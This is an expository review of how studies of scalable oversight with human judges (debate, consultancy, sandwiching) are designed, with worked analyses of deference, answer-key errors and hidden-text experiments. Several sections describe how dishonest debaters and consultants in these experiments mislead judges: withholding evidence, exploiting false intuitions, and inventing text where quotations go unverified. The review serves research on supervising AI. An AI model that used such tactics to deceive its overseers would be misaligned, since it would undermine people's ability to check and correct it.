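# Design flaws in studies of scalable oversight with human judges

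## How is a study of oversight with human judges built?

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems when they know more about a task than their supervisors or are better at it. Much of the training of language models relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that reads well, training rewards answers that read well, whether or not they are true. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

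Several proposed oversight methods use AI to help the supervisor. Two copies of a model might argue with each other, or the supervisor might cross-examine a single model. To test such a method, researchers have human judges use it to decide which answer to a question is correct, then score their decisions. Researchers can't score decisions on questions that no human can answer, so they choose questions whose answers they know and judges who don't know them. Some studies recruit people with no training in the subject. Others set a time limit too short for reading the material, or hide from the judge a text that the AI can read (a hidden-text design). Each of these creates an expertise gap, the difference between what the judge can work out alone and what the model or debater knows or can do. This gap stands in for the one between people and a future system that knows more than any of them.

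### Debate and the call for human experiments

Most of these experiments test a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning this zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

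"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still weigh the point once an agent raises it. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. One debate follows a single path through the tree, and if both agents are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of it.

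Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly. This algorithm can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution, and it can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate with optimal play. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. However, the proof assumes a judge that never misreads an argument. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the central claim holds with human judges was an empirical question.

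In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked psychologists and other social scientists to help test debate as a method of oversight. Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, so they proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge. They also listed requirements for a suitable task. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not know it at the start, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts, because a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless. The debate should be too short to contain a complete proof of the answer. The judge should also not be able to detect a lie from a debater's manner, such as a slow reply or a change in tone of voice. Irving and Askell conceded that one experiment may not meet all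 these requirements because some of them conflict. For example, if the experimenters can establish the answer to a question, the judge can often guess it.

### Sandwiching

Two years later Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to use real models in such experiments. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) started with GPT-3, a language model trained on a lot of medical text. GPT-3 could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it imitated those strangers. Getting it to give the better advice, and recognizing that advice, looked like a small version of the long-term problem.

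The proposed experiment, sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. The researchers try to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In Cotra's first example, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers had trained it. In the second, people who know little economics or physics would do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields. In the third, people who are fluent in either English or French and barely know the other would train a model to translate between them.

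Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a working design. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written, and the experts only assess the outcome at the end of each cycle. In their first experiment, they relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an existing set of questions with marked answers. The later studies described here also score their judges against an answer key, meaning the answers that the experimenters treat as correct. This makes a study far cheaper, but it leaves no expert to notice when the key is wrong.

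### Who argues, and for which answer

In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually prepare a question with one correct and one incorrect answer instead, and assign one debater to defend each.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison called consultancy to show what the second debater adds. The judge talks to one consultant, who defends an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the only source of advice is actively misleading on half of the questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person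 deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge, except that an ordinary chatbot has not been told which side to take.

Open consultancy is closer to that everyday case. The consultant defends the answer it prefers, so it is right as often as the model is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which developers would also train the consultant to convince the evaluator. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, dropped the training but still let the consultant choose its side. Most later writers, including Recchia and colleagues, use the term in this looser sense. Kenton and colleagues considered the free conversations in Bowman and colleagues' experiment close to open consultancy too. They also added an open debate, where one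 debater defends the answer the model prefers and the other opposes it.

These rules affect how well a judge can score through deference, which means accepting the model's answer without checking it. A judge who always defers scores 50% in consultancy, however good the model is, but matches the model's accuracy in open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues chose their questions so that the model's answer was right on three of every four, so a participant who simply copied it would have scored 75%. Judges can't defer in this way in a debate, because the two debaters disagree.

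### One question from start to finish

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, for example, each trial uses a question about a science-fiction story of about 6,000 words or word fragments. The question comes from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. QuALITY supplies four answers to each question, and the experimenters keep the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often marked as the best decoy. Two debaters are randomly assigned one answer each and can read the whole story. The judge sees the question and the two answers.

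The judge enters an initial probability for each answer, such as 50% each, before the debate starts. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can have at most 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The debater chooses the quotations, and the software highlights them so the judge knows they are genuine. The judge and the debaters then take turns. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or demand evidence, and gives an updated probability that the debaters can see. The judge may stop after any round, and the latest probability becomes final.

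The final probability then meets the answer key. If p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who continues three times and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.30, or about −3.47 if the 90% is on the wrong answer, since p is then 0.1. The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges score best on average by reporting the probability they really hold, leaving aside the small penalty for length. Most studies also report plain accuracy. Recchia and colleagues, for example, counted a judgment as correct when the participant gave the correct answer more than 50%, which treats judges at 51% and 99% alike.

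A judge's first probability matters as much as the last, because the difference between them is the only direct record of how the exchange changed that judge's belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then showed them a finished debate and asked again. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt with exploratory research. In some experiments, the second question covered a related claim instead, to see whether a corrected belief carried over. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) took a verdict only after the debate. It tested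 whether rhetorical tricks sway judges by comparing people who read a doctored debate with other people who read the plain version.

### The main studies

The table lists the main experiments with human judges. One not yet discussed is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), in which people judged statements about COVID-19 based on arguments by AI debaters or consultants.

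| Year | Study | Judges | Task | Source of the expertise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bowman and colleagues | 10 people hired through the data-labelling firm Surge AI, five per task | Exam questions from the MMLU test; questions on long stories from QuALITY | Specialist knowledge; a five-minute limit |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | 19 people at New York University, who served as debaters and judges | Questions on science-fiction stories from QuALITY | Story hidden from the judge |
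| 2025 | Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific | Law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language | Lack of domain knowledge |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream or sceptical views | True and false claims about COVID-19 | No access to the scientific sources |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | 369 people from Prolific | Naming the culprit in a detective story | Story hidden from the judge |
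| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | 507 people over five experiments | Claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology | Non-experts facing a stronger model, with no hidden text |

Kenton and colleagues describe related work by two other groups. In experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues held one-turn and two-turn debates between people, again on QuALITY. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues put AI debaters before both human judges and language-model judges, which are weaker AI models that take the place of a person. Kenton and colleagues used only language-model judges, so their own large study has no row in the table.

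### Flaws that analysis can repair, and flaws it cannot

Every one of these studies had at least minor problems, but many do little harm because the data already collected contain the information needed to fix them. Liu and colleagues received 400 submissions and removed 31 from people who had failed a check on the story or had read faster than 400 words a minute. Recchia and colleagues followed preregistered rules to replace participants who rushed or misunderstood the instructions. If an answer key contains a mistake, researchers can regrade the recorded answers, or drop the question if both answers were defensible. A wrong statistical test is even easier to fix.

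Judges who knew the answers beforehand are a different matter. Suppose that a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and defers to the model on all the others, and that the model is right on a share m of questions, whether or not the judge knows them. The judge's accuracy with the model's help is then

k + (1 − k)m.

If the judge knows the answers to 30% of the questions (k = 0.3) and guesses between two answers on the rest, the judge alone scores 65%. The model alone scores 70% (m = 0.7). If the judge instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the two together score 79%. This looks like successful oversight, but the judge has not examined any arguments. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and concluded that this strategy may account for part of the gain on the exam questions. That part would not carry over to a stronger model, because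 k shrinks as the questions get harder for people.

An analyst can only partly correct for judges' prior knowledge after a study has been run. On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who had done far better unaided than the other four, and better than the model. This removes an obvious expert, but the remaining participants still bring their own knowledge. Dropping every question on which a judge started out confident removes more of that knowledge, but it misses half-knowledge, such as a vague memory that makes one argument sound right. It also leaves a smaller and probably harder set of questions than originally planned. A full correction would require a record of how a judge without that knowledge would have decided, which nobody collected. Analysis also can't supply a missing comparison group, even when the study's conclusion depends on one.

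Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy comparison until June, so judges may have had more practice by the time they worked with a consultant. Since the sessions are dated, an analyst could compare only those from the months when both were running, but this would reduce the sample.

Researchers have to find the flaws that no analysis can correct while they are still planning the study, when a change takes little more than rewriting a set of questions. Afterwards the budget is spent, and the judges cannot judge the same question again as if for the first time. Looking early also matters because prior knowledge raises the judges' scores, and a research team has less reason to look for a mistake in a result it was hoping for.

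Irving and Askell found one design flaw early, while it was still easy to fix. In an informal debate they ran on a question in theoretical computer science, the debaters had almost no contact with the layperson judging them. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never cleared up the misunderstanding. For the second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the finished transcript to other judges who had not taken part.

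## Is the gap between people and the model wide enough to test oversight?

A sandwiching experiment needs participants who are clearly worse at the task than the model, and experts or an answer key clearly better than it. If the participants are about as good as the model, they hardly need its help, and a good score is little evidence that oversight worked. If the experts or the answer key are no better than the model, nobody can tell when the participants have accepted a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, partly to find out whether any existing task met both conditions. They concluded that two did. But on one of them the participants were only slightly worse than the model, and newer models have since caught up with the experts or answer key.

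### The first sandwiching experiment

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with human feedback to be helpful. Five participants worked on each of two tasks. One was MMLU, whose four-choice questions come largely from practice exams for schools, universities and professions. In one law question, a deed limits how buyers may divide up farmland, and the choices are that the limit is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The other task was QuALITY, in which participants could see the story but had only five minutes to answer. The stories are about 5,000 words long and normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

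Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone, so any benefit from practice would have made the model's help look less useful. Participants could question the model however they liked, and could clear the conversation and start again. For each question, they rated their confidence in their answer on a five-step scale and then saw the correct answer, which real overseers never would.

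| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote of people working alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues got the model's best score by sampling 20 chains of reasoning for each question and keeping the one that a model of human preferences rated highest. The majority votes give more weight to confident answers.

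People using the model beat the best-prompted model alone by about 10 points on both tasks. Bowman and colleagues called this result encouraging but too weak to justify using the method when the stakes are high, because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

The table also shows that the model had little advantage over participants on MMLU. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average participant. It led by 4.7 points when its prompt included five example questions with their answers, and by 8.4 points with the most elaborate prompting. Even that lead disappears when participants pool their answers, since their majority vote scored 66.0% without the model. On QuALITY, the best-prompted model led by 18.3 points and pooling made almost no difference. Presumably pooling helped on MMLU because participants knew different facts, but couldn't make up for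 the time they all lacked on QuALITY.

### Two participants who beat the model

These averages leave out one of the five participants on each task, whom Bowman and colleagues excluded. The participant excluded from MMLU had scored 84% unaided and the one excluded from QuALITY 89%, both far above the model's best score. Including them raises the unaided average to about 62.6% on MMLU, or (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5, and to about 56.7% on QuALITY. The best-prompted model's lead then shrinks to 3.0 points on MMLU, which could easily be chance with 100 questions, and to 10.2 points on QuALITY.

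Bowman and colleagues argued that the exclusion was justified because sandwiching assumes that participants lack something the model can supply, and these two participants probably already had it. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They conceded that the exclusion was "a real but unavoidable selection effect", because a study without such people is less likely to detect when the model's help makes no difference.

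A study of oversight has little use for a judge who outperforms the model, but Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because of their unaided scores, and the study compares the unaided average with the average of people helped by the model. Removing the highest scores lowers the unaided average and makes the model's help look more valuable. If both people had been kept and had scored the same with the model as without it, the benefit would be 14.6 points instead of 18.2 on MMLU, and 22.6 instead of 28.2 on QuALITY, so a large benefit would probably remain. A qualifying test on separate questions before the experiment would probably have identified the same people without biasing the comparison. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that one recruit in five was already better than the model, in a group meant to represent people who are worse.

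### What deference alone would score

The earlier formula for deference, k + (1 − k)m, can be applied to the remaining participants. On four-choice questions, someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 alone, so an unaided score of 57.2% implies that k is about 43%. The model's direct answers are right 57.2% of the time (m = 0.572), so the two together would score

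0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

That is 75.6% with no skill at checking. The participants scored 75.4%.

Such a close match is partly luck, because the calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that people know what they know. In reality, people sometimes stick with a wrong answer they feel sure of, or hand over a question they could have answered, and both lower the score. The other assumption is that the model's errors are independent of people's knowledge, so that it does no better on the questions they know than on the rest. To see how much this matters, write a for the model's accuracy on the questions people know. Deference then scores

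m + k(1 − a),

which is the model's own accuracy plus the questions that people know and the model would have missed. If the model gets every one of those questions right, deference adds nothing and the score stays at 57.2%. If people and the model know entirely different things, the score can reach 100%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports data that suggest where a real task might lie between these extremes. In this Google DeepMind study, 475 people and an AI system separately judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. By majority vote, people were right on 80.6% of all sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 where the AI was least confident. The AI's accuracy fell much further, from 87.7% to 60.5%. People and the AI therefore tended to find the same sentences hard, but the overlap was only partial.

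If MMLU is similar, 75.6% is too high an estimate for deference. For example, if the 52-billion-parameter model was right on 70% of the questions that participants knew, deference would score about 70%. Participants scored five points higher, which could be due to something better than deference, such as real checking. But participants could also make the model more accurate just by telling it to reason step by step. If that raised it to its best score of 65.6%, deference with independent errors would give about 80%, more than participants achieved. Their accuracy on MMLU is therefore no evidence either way on whether they could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

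Jain and colleagues also showed that a human-AI team can outscore both of its members without any oversight. They used the AI's verdict where it was confident and the people's majority vote elsewhere. This combination scored 89.3%, higher than the AI or the people alone, even though the people never saw the AI's verdicts.

For QuALITY, the same calculation gives k ≈ 31% and a deference score of 72.0% with the model's direct answers, or 77.3% with its best ones. The participants scored 76.8%, close to the higher figure, even though they had only five minutes and elaborate prompting takes time. This is somewhat better evidence that they were doing more than deferring.

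### Longer conversations, lower accuracy

In their notes, participants described plenty of checking. On MMLU, they asked about each answer separately, reset the conversation and looked for contradictions. If this checking raised their scores, one might expect more questioning to go with more correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and found the opposite on MMLU. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In a second dataset, from a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 turns. On QuALITY, neither dataset showed a significant relationship between number of turns and accuracy.

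This is why Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference explains part of the gain on MMLU. People may also talk for longer about hard questions and get more of those wrong, so longer conversations could have lower accuracy even if each extra turn helped. But if this were the only explanation, the same pattern should appear on QuALITY, where conversations in the original data varied about as much in length.

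The majority votes also suggest that the two tasks differed. On MMLU, pooling answers added 8.8 points when people worked alone, but only 2.6 when they had the model. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. MMLU participants who all accepted answers from the same model would have shared its mistakes, which voting can't remove. QuALITY participants evidently still made different mistakes with the model's help, perhaps because each could check its answers against the story, while MMLU participants had no text to search. The QuALITY participants' notes describe several checks of this kind, including asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story for it.

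Confidence followed a similar pattern. With the model's help, MMLU participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error, the typical distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY, calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. With four people per task this is only suggestive, but the QuALITY result looks like better evidence of oversight than the MMLU result. This fits a later finding by Recchia and colleagues. When they chose questions participants were unlikely to know, people with a model's help no longer beat the model alone.

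### When the answer key falls behind the model

Bowman and colleagues' expert scores in the table come from outside their experiment. The 90.0% for MMLU is what the test's creators estimated a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who read without a time limit. The rough MMLU estimate was good enough in 2022 because the model's best score was 24 points lower.

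By 2026 that room had gone. The software vendor Atlan, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts leading models above 88% on MMLU. If people still know 43% of the answers, and the model's errors are independent of what they know, people who deferred to a model at 88% on the other questions would score about 93%, more than the experts' supposed 90%. Atlan also cites an estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors in their answer keys. If so, someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 93.5%, and a method of oversight could hardly improve on deference.

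On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the best model now outscores the specialists who are supposed to rank above it in a sandwiching study. According to the benchmark aggregator CodeSOTA, specialists score about 65% in their own field, while the best model scored about 92% in April 2026. The answer key can still be right, because the person who wrote a question knows more about it than a colleague seeing it for the first time. But specialists brought in to judge participants' answers would now do worse on these questions than the model they are supposed to check.

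Mistakes in an answer key do more harm as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 6.5% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the model actually answers 65% of the questions correctly, about 11% of its apparent mistakes are really the key's. If it answers 95% correctly, it will score about 89% against the key, and 57% of its apparent mistakes will be the key's. The questions a model appears to get wrong matter most in a study of oversight, because they are meant to show whether judges notice its mistakes. A judge who overruled the 95% model whenever it disagreed with the key would get full marks but be wrong in most of those cases.

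Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found this problem in answer keys written by leading specialists. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several, but when the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answers to these problems all turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

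If an oversight study had relied on this answer key, it would have counted judges as fooled when they rightly accepted the model's answers to those problems. This case is not unusual. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also found broken evaluations, with models close to the maximum score.

Going back to the experts works well for a physics calculation, because they can redo the disputed step. But reviewers who look only at disagreements between the model and the key will miss every question on which both give the same wrong answer. And if the experts can't redo the reasoning themselves, they are in the same position as the judges in the study, because they have to decide whether the model's argument is good enough to change the key.

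### Answers that don't require a better expert

Some researchers still use experts as the reference. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) does so in a sandwiching study where users with little knowledge of software development direct a strong model. The experts evaluate the result without doing the task, so they don't have to outperform the model. This may keep experts useful for longer, at least where a good result is easier to recognise than to produce.

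Another approach is to write test questions whose answers are known in advance. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used AI to reconstruct experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and to plant a flaw in a copy of each, typically by changing only 2% of the text. Test-takers have to say which of the two proposals is sounder. The researchers know the answer because they know which proposal they altered, so they don't need an expert who is better than the model at spotting flaws. The best AI models chose the original in both orders of presentation on 78–79% of the 1,858 pairs.

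Planting a flaw doesn't guarantee that the answer key is correct. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in the field review a sample of the pairs, and estimated that 86% were valid. Some of the models' apparent failures are therefore probably errors in the test. To make the test harder, the researchers had also removed pairs that a panel of models solved easily. Such filtering can raise the share of bad items, because the questions that strong models seem to fail include many where the key is wrong. Choosing questions for an oversight study by looking for a model's mistakes carries the same risk.

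An answer key made of planted errors can also be incomplete. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. But the papers may also have had flaws of their own, which the key would not list. If a judge reports a flaw that isn't in the key, it could be a real flaw or a false alarm. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence could have scored very well.

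The one physics problem that GPT-6 Astra failed also gave the result, a curve, and asked for an equation that would produce it. Whoever wrote the problem therefore had information that the solver lacked. This made the answer key more reliable than the model's answer, but Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involved some play on the wording of the question. Such an advantage is useful only if the judge and the model could, in principle, work out the answer from what they have.

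If a machine can check the answers, no expert is needed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked through the available benchmarks with machine-checkable answers and found that most either were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. They chose 976 programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and 120 visual puzzles, where the answer has to match a hidden grid exactly. Their judges were all AI models. Such tasks are unlike the ones that make oversight difficult, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as an open question whether their findings apply where no program can check the answer.

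Questions about the future avoid some of these problems. Researchers could ask judges about an event that hasn't happened yet, let the model argue its case, and score the judges once the outcome is known. Nobody can look up the answer or have learned it beforehand. None of the main studies with human judges has done this, perhaps because it requires many questions and a wait for the outcomes. Even when a judge is perfectly calibrated, one in five of the events they give an 80% chance won't happen, so a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a judgement was.

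When experts can't give full answers, partial ones may be enough for some purposes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that experts who can't give the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be certain that it isn't heart disease. Suppose an expert rules out one option on each four-choice question, chosen at random from the three wrong ones. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions, it must be wrong on about 15%. This method estimates overall accuracy without a complete answer key. But it doesn't show which of the remaining answers were right, and the estimate is biased if experts mostly rule out options that nobody would choose.

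### Four measurements before choosing a task

A small pilot can show whether the gaps in performance on a task are wide enough for an oversight study. It needs to measure how well the judges do unaided, how well the model does alone, how well the judges would score if they simply accepted the model's answers, and how accurate the experts or the answer key are.

The unaided score should be recent and come from the same kind of people and questions as the main study, with nobody removed for doing well. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, a more practised group of raters from the same pool scored 82.7% unaided, up from 75.1% in the first round, which reduced the AI's lead over the average individual from 12.6 points to 5.0.

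A starting score below chance also needs careful interpretation. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Guessing between two statements gives 50% on average, so more than half of that rise would occur if judges merely lost faith in a false belief and then guessed. The groups in two of their other experiments began at about 51%, so the low start may also have been partly bad luck.

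The model's score has to come from the study's own questions. Carro and colleagues instead inferred their debater's advantage from general leaderboards, which they acknowledged was a limited measure. The score should also reflect the best available prompting, because on MMLU in 2022 the choice of prompt determined whether there was any gap.

For debate, it's worth measuring how well the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as how many problems it can solve. Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models, two of which had almost the same gap in solving ability on the programming problems. The debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2% in one pair, compared with 67.7% and 59.0% in the other. Debate improved the first judge's verdicts by up to 14 points over consultancy, on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, but it made no clear difference to the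 second's. The first debater was much better than its judge at recognising wrong answers, while the second was only about as good as its judge. With only five pairs compared, this check is promising but not established.

Researchers can test simple deference without recruiting more participants. If the pilot records each person's answers and confidence, and the model answers the same questions, researchers can keep the answers each person was confident in, replace the rest with the model's, and score the result against the answer key. They don't have to assume that people judge their own knowledge accurately or that people and the model err independently, because the data already reflect any overconfidence and shared errors. Bowman and colleagues could have done this in 2022, since they had participants' confidence levels and had run the model on the full sets from which they drew the questions.

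To measure the ceiling, experts should answer a sample of questions without seeing the answer key or the model's answers. The sample should include questions on which the model and the key agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss mistakes they share. If the experts disagree with the key about as often as the model does, the key can't reliably show when the model is wrong.

An oversight method can show a benefit only in the gap between the accuracy people reach by simply deferring to the model and the highest accuracy possible on the task. On MMLU in 2022, this gap was roughly 14 points, from 75.6% to the supposed ceiling of 90%. That left ample room for a method expected to add five points, provided the study was large enough to detect the gain. With a model at 88% and the same answer key, the gap is less than one point, and the task would be unsuitable however many people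 took part.

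## What should the judges not know, and who should they be?

A pilot can show that judges score well below the model without showing why. The judges may not have seen the text that contains the answer, know enough about the subject, or be able to follow the reasoning. A future AI system could have all three advantages over its overseers, but the best results so far come from experiments in which the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't seen the text.

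### Text, knowledge and reasoning

Three people judging whether a bridge design is safe could each need a different kind of help. An engineer who hasn't seen the drawings just needs someone to point to the right one. A person who has all the drawings but doesn't know how much weight a steel beam can carry needs a lesson, and has to decide whether to believe it. A person who knows the facts but gets lost in a forty-step calculation needs it broken into steps small enough to check.

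A good result with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence about the other two gaps. It shows that judges can use evidence they understand and know to be genuine, once somebody picks it out for them. A bad result would be more informative, because judges who go wrong with readable, genuine evidence are unlikely to do better with evidence they can neither understand nor check.

None of the main studies with human judges isolates reasoning skill. The closest human experiments are those Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI in 2020, which Michael and colleagues describe. People debated simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts, and both debaters would know it contained a mistake but couldn't say confidently where. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in debates about stories, perhaps because questions about stories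 rarely depend on long chains of reasoning.

Some evidence also comes from AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report early tests in which GPT-4 debated in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, with no text hidden. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debate than when it answered alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with newer models. Elasky and colleagues later found gains on programming problems, which suggests that this was good advice, though their judges were AI models too.

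### Hiding a story from the judge

The experiment by Michael and colleagues was the first large test with a hidden text. Its 19 participants were 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

The researchers chose questions about science-fiction stories that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader without a time limit had got right. They left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story. The judges did start out ignorant, since in 91% of debates their first probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

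Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and judges saw less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Even a perfect judge would probably not have reached 100%, because some questions were arguable. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate had an advantage only when skilled people argued.

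The researchers then examined the sessions in which the judge had been wrong and labelled the causes, often giving one session several labels.

| Cause of the judge's mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
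| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Question or answer key was faulty | 4% | 13% |

Michael and colleagues think this favours debate. They expect practice to prevent many of the mistakes in debates, such as stopping too early or overlooking a good quotation, while a more skilled consultant would be even better at hiding evidence. This is plausible, but each column covers only about 25 mistaken judgements. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve with practice, and nobody yet knows whether honest or dishonest debaters would gain more.

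Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each statement, and the software kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Their mistakes had similar causes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Two teams, one using human debaters and one using AI, have now found a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy, so the finding is fairly solid for this kind of story.

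### How far the story results reach

In Michael and colleagues' study, the questions came from short science-fiction stories, the judges had no prior opinions about the answers, and the debaters' only advantage was having read the text. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would also help with larger gaps in knowledge, or when debaters are much better than the judge at reasoning or persuasion. They also point out that some knowledge may be hard to put into words. A debater can settle a question about a story by quoting a few sentences, but a radiologist may sense that a scan looks wrong from having seen thousands of others, and have no such evidence to quote.

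Another limit is that the software in both experiments guaranteed that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without this guarantee, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. In their tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could only argue, and it was much higher when they could only quote than when they could do both. If human judges respond similarly, much of their accuracy comes from genuine quotations, and the arguments around them partly offset that benefit. A judge in a medical or scientific dispute may have no evidence as trustworthy as a verified quotation.

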